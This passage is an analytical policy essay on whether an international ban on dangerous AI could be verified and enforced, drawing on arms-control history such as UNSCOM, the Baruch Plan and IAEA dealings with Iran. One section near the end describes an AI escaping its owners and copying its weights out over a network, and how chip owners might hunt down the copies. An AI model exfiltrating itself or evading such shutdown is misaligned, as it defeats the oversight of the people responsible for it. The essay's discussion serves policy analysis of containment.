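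A more ambitious method is a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose a man wants to prove to a colour-blind friend that two balls have different colours. The friend hides the balls behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. The man then says whether they were swapped. If the balls were identical, he could only guess, and his chance of being right ten times in a row would be about one in a thousand. Ten right answers would therefore convince the friend that the colours differ without telling him which ball is which colour.

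The owner of a data centre could in principle prove in this way that every recorded job stayed below a limit, without showing anybody the code. The proof would not reveal jobs left out of the records. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses this with a method for fingerprinting all the data that enters or leaves a cluster, without needing a processor that both sides trust. Speed is another difficulty. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) cites proven limits on how quickly anyone can check a computation that relies on outside resources, even when nothing has to be kept secret.

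Daley admits that nobody has shown that filters would work against a determined state, and that filters can't control what intelligence agencies work out from other sources. Filters are also of little use for checking a ban on research, because engineers can restrict what a sensor reports, but a scientist answering an inspector's questions may easily give away unrelated information. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check such a ban and treats loss of privacy as a drawback when ranking them.

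None of this helps if governments do not want a deal. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* makes that objection to the emphasis on spying. When an interviewer asked the American vice-president, JD Vance, about pausing dangerous AI development, he said he did not know, because China might not pause too. But governments can change their minds. Vaynman argues in a new book, summarised in New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, that uncertainty after a change of leader or social unrest can open the way to arms control.

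### What spying did to UNSCOM

A neutral inspection body could in principle see everything and tell each side only whether the other was complying. Coe and Vaynman think this works only if both sides trust the inspectors to report violations and to keep spies out. UNSCOM, the UN's commission in Iraq, relied on governments for staff and intelligence, which gave their spies access.

The United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow Saddam Hussein. The CIA placed people in inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Saddam's palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors had good reason to search them, but he also lived there. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes also handled his personal security. Recordings of his meetings show officials discussing whether inspectors' requests would endanger the regime. Most of the visits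 Iraq obstructed were to sites of this kind, and senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

In December 1998 UNSCOM's inspectors left Iraq shortly before American and British forces began four days of bombing, whose targets included Saddam's security organisations. Within weeks, American newspapers reported that the United States had used UNSCOM to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. Iraq never let UNSCOM back in. A year after the bombing, the Security Council replaced it with a body that employed its own inspectors instead of borrowing them from governments, but Iraq did not admit them until November 2002.

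Coe and Vaynman believe that if inspections had posed no threat to Saddam, Iraq would have accepted them and there would have been no war in 2003. That is hard to know, since removing Saddam had been official American policy since 1998. It is much clearer that the threat damaged the inspections. A new agency would still need intelligence from its members, because inspectors have rarely found a secret site without it. The agency could accept their tips and give them only its findings in return, though an inspector could still secretly work for his own government, even if the rules forbade it.

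### Who would give the orders

MIRI has proposed two very different councils to command the inspectors. The 15-seat council in its online draft gives each member one vote and no veto. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could keep an emergency change to the training limits in force worldwide, even if neither the United States nor China voted for it. Appointing or removing the Director-General takes a two-thirds vote.

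In the later paper by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would form a two-member council and have to agree on any new step, though they could invite other states to join a debate. The two countries would also fund the whole regular budget between them, so either could cripple the agency by withholding its share, much as unpaid American dues have disrupted the OPCW.

The voting rule affects how easily the agency can act, and how easily somebody can misuse it. Suppose each member would approve a justified inspection with a probability of 80% and an abusive one with a probability of 10%, and that members decide independently:

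| Votes needed | Justified inspection goes ahead | Abusive inspection goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Both of 2 | 64% | 1% |
| All of 5 | 33% | 0.001% |
| 3 of 5 | 94% | 0.9% |
| 8 of 15 | 99.6% | 0.003% |

The 15-seat council looks best in the calculation, but governments vote with their allies, and a bloc of eight that always voted together would have complete control. The calculation also leaves out the suspect's own vote, which is a veto on a two-member council. However, the United States and China are unlikely to join a body that could outvote them, so the two-member council has a better chance of being created, despite its worse result. It would give other countries very little protection from the two that ran it.

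Powerful members can also put pressure on the staff. In 2002 the United States led a campaign to remove the OPCW's first director-general, José Bustani, who had been trying to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention. Members dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. The next year an international tribunal ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded him compensation, but he did not get the job back. One advantage of MIRI's two-member council is that neither country could remove the Director-General alone.

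### Whether the monitor could become a tyranny

Helm-Burger proposes a monitor and dreads what a president might do with it, but writes in *A path to human autonomy* that he sees "no better alternatives available".

His fear is reasonable, because AI would remove a practical limit on dictators, which is that they depend on many people who might refuse an order or tell a journalist. The East German secret police had about 90,000 full-time staff for 16 million people, or roughly one for every 180. At that rate a world monitor would need about 45 million staff, but if an accurate AI did the watching, about 17,000 might be enough.

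Scher and colleagues reply that unrestrained AI is the greater danger to freedom. They expect a private company to build superintelligence, perhaps with government help, leaving between one and ten people in control of it. If the system obeyed them, they might gain unrivalled economic and military power. A ban would give societies time to decide how to govern the technology. They add that the American government already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear plants and restricts the publication of nuclear research.

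This reply supports MIRI's agency better than it supports Helm-Burger's project. MIRI's treaty would forbid its own members to build superintelligence, so the agency would never control one, whereas Helm-Burger's project would build and keep the most powerful tools in the world. The reply also depends on one group getting far ahead. If several companies reached the same point at about the same time, none of them could easily dominate the others.

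A monitor reduces the overall risk of tyranny only if

q < r × p

where p is the chance that unrestrained AI ends in tyranny, r is the share of that risk the monitor removes, and q is the chance that the monitor becomes a tyranny itself. If p is 10% and r is one half, q must be below 5%. For a monitor that lasted fifty years, that means a risk of about one in a thousand each year. Nobody can estimate such a small risk with any confidence. People who think AI is likely to kill everyone would reasonably accept a higher one.

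### Checks on the monitor

Scher and colleagues name multilateral control, narrow powers and transparency as safeguards. States could share control without each having a veto. Cryptographers can split a digital key among five holders so that any three must act together to use it. The monitor's AI could need such a key to search a new set of records. This would protect against one rogue government, though a state that hosted the machines might try to copy the AI and run it without the key.

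Rivals who hold the keys could also act together against everyone else. Some scholars think the United States and the Soviet Union did this in the 1960s, when they promoted the Non-Proliferation Treaty and pressed other states to give up nuclear weapons. At least three of the five keys should therefore belong to countries without a leading AI industry, so that the strongest powers could not use the system without at least one of those countries.

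A monitor's powers are hard to limit in writing. Scher and colleagues concede that their definition of AI may be too broad and needs refining to exclude harmless software such as spellcheckers. The Director-General could also use emergency powers to widen the ban on research temporarily. Physical limits are more dependable than legal ones, because a device that can only count chips can't be used to read private letters. A general-purpose AI with access to many kinds of records lacks that safeguard, since an official could give it a new target with a one-sentence instruction. A narrow mandate therefore offers less protection as the tool AI becomes more capable.

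People and companies would also need a way to challenge the agency. MIRI's treaty has a process for disputes, but a researcher might need to appeal without the help of a government that disliked him. In 2001 the Security Council put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on a list of suspected supporters of terrorism, and governments froze his assets without a hearing. The European Court of Justice ruled in 2008 that the European Union's freeze had violated his rights. The Security Council created an independent ombudsperson the following year to review such cases, and later made her recommendations hard to overrule. Kadi came off the list in 2012. Eleven years is too long for a laboratory to stay shut by mistake, so an emergency order to close one should lapse unless independent judges uphold it within weeks.

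Auditors could test these checks before anyone relied on them. They could have officials order improper searches, for example of an opposition politician's records, and count how many the staff or the software refused. They should repeat the test, unannounced, after a change of government. But staff who refuse an improper order from someone they don't know may still obey one from their president.

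Evidence that one of the strongest members had lost a case and complied would be more convincing. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had acted unlawfully in Nicaragua. The United States ignored the judgment and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. In 2003 it lost a World Trade Organization case about steel tariffs, and dropped them when the European Union was about to impose its own in return.

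## Whether a violation could be stopped in time

A monitor can find a forbidden project and still be too late. Somebody has to detect the violation, establish who is responsible, decide what to do and then do it, all before the breakout time runs out:

detection + attribution + decision + action < breakout time

Detection depends partly on luck. If inspectors have a 10% chance of noticing a project in any given month, their chance of noticing it within n months is 1 − 0.9^n. They would catch a twelve-month project about 72% of the time and a three-month one about 27% of the time.

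These figures assume that governments respond instantly. If they take four months, inspectors have to notice the twelve-month project in its first eight months, and the chance of stopping it falls to 57%. The three-month project always succeeds because it finishes before governments respond.

Better detection helps most against slow projects. With a four-month response, doubling the monthly chance of detection to 20% would stop a twelve-month project 83% of the time, while cutting the response to one month instead would stop it 69% of the time. Better detection would stop a five-month project 20% of the time, and the faster response 34%. These figures probably overstate the chance of stopping a project, because a project is usually hardest to notice at the start, when there is most time to stop it.

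### How long the world would have

| Violation | Breakout time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Bomb from nearly ready plutonium or highly enriched uranium | Days to weeks | The IAEA's planning figures |
| Bomb after seizing a civilian plant | 12 months or less | An American negotiator's guess in 1946 |
| Bomb from nothing | Three years or more | The history of states that built one |
| Transmissible virus after release | About 39 days | Arithmetic on an assumed doubling time |
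| Training run above MIRI's limit | Under 3 hours on 100,000 H100s, two years on 16 | Arithmetic, but the model might not be dangerous |
| Runaway self-improvement | A few months to more than ten years | Guesses |

The figure for a virus is the time an outbreak would take to grow from ten cases to about 8,100 if cases doubled every four days. Health workers stopped the SARS outbreak of 2003 at about that size. They might lose control of a virus much sooner if infected people spread it before feeling ill, which SARS patients rarely did.

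The guesses about self-improvement differ partly because they describe different projects. Dean Ball made the lowest guess, for the leading laboratories, and the AI Futures Project made the highest, for a secret project with far fewer chips, but nobody has measured self-improvement in either case.

### Why threats weaken near the finish

The threat of punishment might deter violations. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?*, a 2026 study by Tobias Sytsma and Alvin Moon, uses game theory to work out when states racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, would hold back. In the model, each state first chooses how closely to oversee its own AI industry, beyond what its domestic policy already requires. The states then choose repeatedly, until AGI arrives, whether to comply, race openly or cheat in secret. They cannot directly observe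 whether their rivals are complying.

Sytsma and Moon find that restraint depends on domestic oversight, because a government that does not know what its own companies are doing can't prove to a rival that they are complying. They recommend registers of computing power, licences, audits and compulsory incident reports. The United States is still some way from having such oversight. Whether a deal is possible depends on the state that has more to lose from openness, so RAND suggests that its rival might help it build the oversight. Even when both states want restraint, it can fail if one doubts that the other will be open.

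In the model, a state that expects to suffer from a catastrophe it might cause has a reason not to cheat. But a state that mainly wants to reach AGI first will hold back only if it expects its rival to catch it.

The threat of punishment weakens as AGI approaches because less time remains to punish a violator. Suppose sanctions would cost a violator $10 billion a month until AGI arrived. They would cost $600 billion in total if AGI were five years away but only $60 billion if it were six months away, and the benefit of building it first would be just as large. The temptation to cheat would therefore be greatest shortly before AGI arrived, when there would also be the least time to stop a violation.

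The study recommends agreeing, well before AGI arrives, on penalties that would still apply afterwards. For example, rivals might promise each other a share of the wealth from AGI, which a cheat would forfeit. But a state with a decisive lead could keep the wealth and ignore the promise. A theoretical model can't show how real governments would behave, but the result about timing seems likely to hold because it assumes little more than a deadline and a punishment that takes time.

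### The plans of 1946

In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, American officials worried about whether a violation of a ban could be stopped in time. Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, chaired a committee on how to control the bombs. Its consultants, led by David Lilienthal and including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, concluded unanimously in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* that a ban policed only by inspectors offered no security against atomic war.

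The consultants wanted danger signals early enough for other countries to act, and they thought inspectors would be too slow. Much of the work needed to produce atomic power is also work towards a bomb, so inspectors would have to wait for evidence of what a government intended. An agency that only inspected would fall behind the science and fail to recognise new methods. Good scientists would find the job dreary, and a single enrichment plant might need 300 inspectors, roughly as many as the IAEA now has for the whole world. As long as countries ran their own plants, each would also suspect the others and so have a reason to start a secret programme.

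*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* proposed international ownership. An Atomic Development Authority would own the world's uranium and thorium mines and run every plant that could make material for a bomb. Governments and companies could operate research reactors and some power stations under licence. The report calls a mine opened by anyone else a "red light". Digging up the uranium would itself be the violation, so inspectors would not need to establish what it was for. The Authority would also do its own research, even on explosives, so that its staff knew what to look for. It would spread its plants among many countries so that no government could gain a great advantage by seizing those on its own territory.

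Two of the plan's technical assumptions were wrong. The consultants believed that the Authority could "denature" reactor fuel to make it useless for bombs, and estimated that a country which diverted such fuel would need two or three years to make weapons from it. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) notes that this is not technically possible. Uranium also proved more abundant than expected, and *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) reports that this made a mining monopoly unworkable by the 1950s. An AI treaty that depends on chips being scarce could fail for a similar reason.

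#### Baruch and the veto

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the United Nations. According to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the consultants had said nothing about enforcement to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union. Baruch thought the plan was worthless without enforcement. In *The Baruch Plan* (1946), his speech of 14 June, he demanded swift and certain punishment that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. "The bomb does not wait upon debate," he told the delegates. He estimated that a country could build a bomb twelve months after seizing one of the Authority's plants, or perhaps much sooner if it had prepared in secret.

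Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, refused to give up the veto. He proposed that countries first ban atomic bombs, destroy them within three months, and only then consider how to check compliance. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working, and the process would begin with a survey of Soviet resources. Zaidi and Dafoe call this arrangement a hidden American veto, because the United States could learn a great deal from the survey and then withdraw.

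Ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the plan on 31 December 1946. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which the others understood as an effective veto. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

The argument over the veto helped defeat the plan. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates were privately calling the clause "unrealistic" soon after Baruch's speech. But the Soviet Union would probably have refused anyway. One of its diplomats told an aide to Baruch that Moscow wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control. The University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* suggests that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable.

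Zaidi and Dafoe think that abolishing the veto would have achieved little, because the only real sanction against the Soviet Union was the threat of war. This seems right, since the United States could make that threat without a Security Council vote. A faster voting rule is useful only if the voters can enforce their decision by means short of war.

Oppenheimer later dismissed Baruch's version as "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement". The IAEA, founded in 1957, got inspectors but no monopoly on mines or plants. The recent proposal for a shared computing organisation, which would hold most of the world's frontier AI chips, is closer to what the consultants wanted.

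### What has followed detection

The IAEA's board reports violations to the Security Council, which has been slow to act on them. An exile group exposed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002. The board reported Iran in 2006, and the Council imposed its first sanctions that December, after Iran ignored its demands (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). The sanctions probably helped bring about the 2015 nuclear deal, but that came eight and a half years later.

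A second case took even longer to reach the Council. Inspectors had been asking Iran about uranium traces at undeclared sites since 2018, according to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026). The IAEA board found Iran in breach on 12 June 2025, then put off reporting it to the Council three times. The board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran on 9 September 2026, fifteen months after the finding, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*.

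Russia and China voted against referring Iran to the UN Security Council, where either can veto new sanctions. When the Council met on the subject that October, both opposed even adopting the agenda, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group had already called the referral "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

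The 2015 Iran nuclear deal included a way round the veto. If a party complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could veto that vote, but doing so would bring the sanctions back. Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. Russia and China, two of Iran's most important partners, called the move invalid. Snapback produced a quick decision, but it could not make them carry it out.

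North Korea is a worse precedent. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions after the country's first nuclear test in 2006 and tightened them repeatedly. The sanctions made the programme more expensive but did not stop it, and North Korea tested five more bombs.

### When bombs replace inspectors

Some governments have used force instead. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor near Baghdad that was under IAEA safeguards, and the Security Council condemned the raid. Iraq never used the reactor. But the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in 2011 that the attack turned a hesitant nuclear weapons effort into a determined secret programme, which inspectors did not discover until after the Gulf War. Israel's 2007 raid on Syria's reactor seems to have worked better, since there is no sign that Assad rebuilt it.

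Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, the day after the board's finding, and the United States soon joined. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three enrichment plants. Both countries attacked nuclear sites again in the war that began on 28 February 2026. In October the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, said there was no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. If so, the strikes have probably delayed an Iranian bomb.

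They also ended most of the inspections. The IAEA withdrew its staff by late June 2025 for their safety, and Iran suspended cooperation under a new law, as Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reported. Inspectors have since returned to the Bushehr power station, most recently in September 2026, but Iran has not let them into any of the bombed sites.

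The most worrying gap is that the IAEA cannot account for Iran's highly enriched uranium. Before the strikes Iran had about 440.9 kg enriched to 60%, which contains roughly 265 kg of uranium-235, or ten of the IAEA's "significant quantities". Reaching 60% takes about 99% of the enrichment work needed for weapons-grade uranium. The agency believes more than 200 kg of this uranium, nearly enough for five bombs, is still at one site, but cannot verify this.

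The IAEA also knows very little about a fourth Iranian enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Iran told the agency about the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit the next day, when the bombing began. Inspectors still do not know exactly where the plant is, according to *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile after losing access* (Weiss, 2026).

In a report on 13 November 2026, the IAEA said it could not rule out the diversion of declared material (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). The agency suggested that Iran restore access gradually. Six days later, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

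Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that the attacks had caused the loss of monitoring. He complained that the agency had condemned the raid on Osirak but was silent about much larger attacks on Iran, according to Mehr News' *Iran rules out IAEA inspection amid continued US threats*. On 29 November Iran's nuclear chief still insisted that the agency could not demand inspections while it refused to condemn the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026).

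Iran is legally required to let inspectors in and has chosen to keep them out, but they were still visiting its main enrichment plants until the bombing started. Strikes can therefore make detection harder even as they lengthen the breakout time. Suppose bombing stretches a twelve-month project to three years but cuts the monthly chance of detection from 10% to 2%. The chance of catching the project before it succeeds falls from 72% to 52%. In this example, bombing raises that chance only if the monthly chance of detection stays above about 3.5%. Satellites and spies may keep it above that level in Iran, but outsiders can't tell.

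Some supporters of an AI ban treat the June 2025 attack as a precedent. In "Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?", from *If Anyone Builds It*, they argue that signatories may have to use force against a state that insists on building superintelligence, though they expect few leaders to take that risk once they understand the danger. The attack shows that governments will sometimes use force to slow a weapons programme, but it is weak evidence that force can restore compliance, because nearly eighteen months later nobody outside Iran can account for the uranium.

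### Violators that are harder to stop

The United States and China are the countries most able to build dangerous AI. Unlike Iran, they have nuclear weapons, so bombing a data centre in either would risk nuclear war. Both can also veto any UN Security Council resolution against them. Other countries could stop selling them chips, but the chips they already had would keep running.

The remaining option is sabotage, as in the standoff known as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Saboteurs need to know when to act, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that observing a rival's progress is harder than the idea's proponents recognise. A rival can watch for new data centres by satellite, but a better algorithm may not visibly change the buildings.

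#### Small groups

Police can deal with a small group in hours if they know where it is. They do not need the Security Council, and a government usually wants to stop terrorists on its own territory, but they may still hesitate. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed seven people with sarin in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994. By the end of that year, police had found traces of sarin's breakdown products near one of its compounds. The cult attacked the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995, apparently to disrupt a large raid that police were preparing. Police carried out the raid two days later, nearly nine months after the Matsumoto attack. They had spent almost all of that time working out who was responsible and deciding to act.

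An anonymous attack can take much longer to trace. After somebody posted anthrax to American politicians and journalists in 2001, the FBI took almost seven years to name the scientist it held responsible. He had killed himself before it could charge him. Punishment that may come seven years later will not deter many people, especially not those who expect to die.

#### A pathogen that is already spreading

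Punishing the attacker doesn't stop a virus that is already spreading, so governments have to slow it down until they can distribute a vaccine. The first Covid-19 vaccines took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to approval, and health organisations now aim for 100 days. Even that would be far too slow without other measures. If cases doubled every four days, ten cases would become more than 300 million in 100 days. If masks, cleaner air and quarantine stretched the doubling time to twelve days, the total would be about 3,200.

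#### An AI that is already spreading

An AI that has escaped its owners creates a similar problem, because the state that built it may no longer be able to stop it. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* warns that when AI systems design their successors with little supervision, the result may be beyond any state's control. Threatening that state would then achieve nothing, and bombing the original data centre would help only if there were no copies elsewhere. A one-terabyte model could be copied out over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in a little over two hours.

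Unlike a virus, though, the copies would need suitable computers. A large model runs on expensive chips, most of which belong to a few companies. Those companies could search for unauthorised copies and switch off the machines running them, within hours if they had agreed on the procedure beforehand. This would work less well if later models could run on ordinary computers, or if a government protected the machines.

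### Deciding in advance

One way to save time is to make the penalty automatic unless somebody votes to stop it, as snapback does. Engineers could apply the same principle to AI chips by making each chip require a digital licence that expires after a week. The monitoring body would renew the licence only while inspectors were satisfied, so a violator would lose its computing power within days, without a vote, an air strike or a seven-year investigation.

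This would help most against a great power, where every other tool is slow or dangerous. It would require chips that a government could not tamper with, which may take years to develop, and it would not affect chips already in use. Whoever issued the licences could also shut down another country's AI industry over an unrelated quarrel. The United States and China would probably each want a share of the key, and requiring both to agree could in effect bring back the veto.

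At present, governments have a reasonable chance of stopping a slow project in a weak state, but a poor chance of stopping a great power or anything already spreading. A measurement of AI's breakout time would be the evidence most likely to change that judgement. If tightly secured experiments showed that runaway self-improvement took two years even with plenty of chips, negotiation and sanctions might have time to work. If it took three weeks, only automatic measures could work, and a treaty without them would be mostly symbolic.

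Governments could test much sooner how quickly they can agree on a response. Without warning, organisers would give officials evidence of a fictional violation and measure how long they took to agree on who was responsible and what to do. The suspect should sometimes be a participating government. If officials repeatedly reached a decision within a week, the four-month response assumed earlier would be too pessimistic. Governments would still have to show that they could carry out the decision.

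Iran may provide the next evidence. If inspectors return and account for all 440.9 kg of uranium, the strikes will have delayed a bomb but interrupted monitoring for a long time. The strikes were meant to prevent a secret weapons project, but they will have helped to hide one if inspectors find that some of the uranium went to a secret enrichment plant after June 2025.
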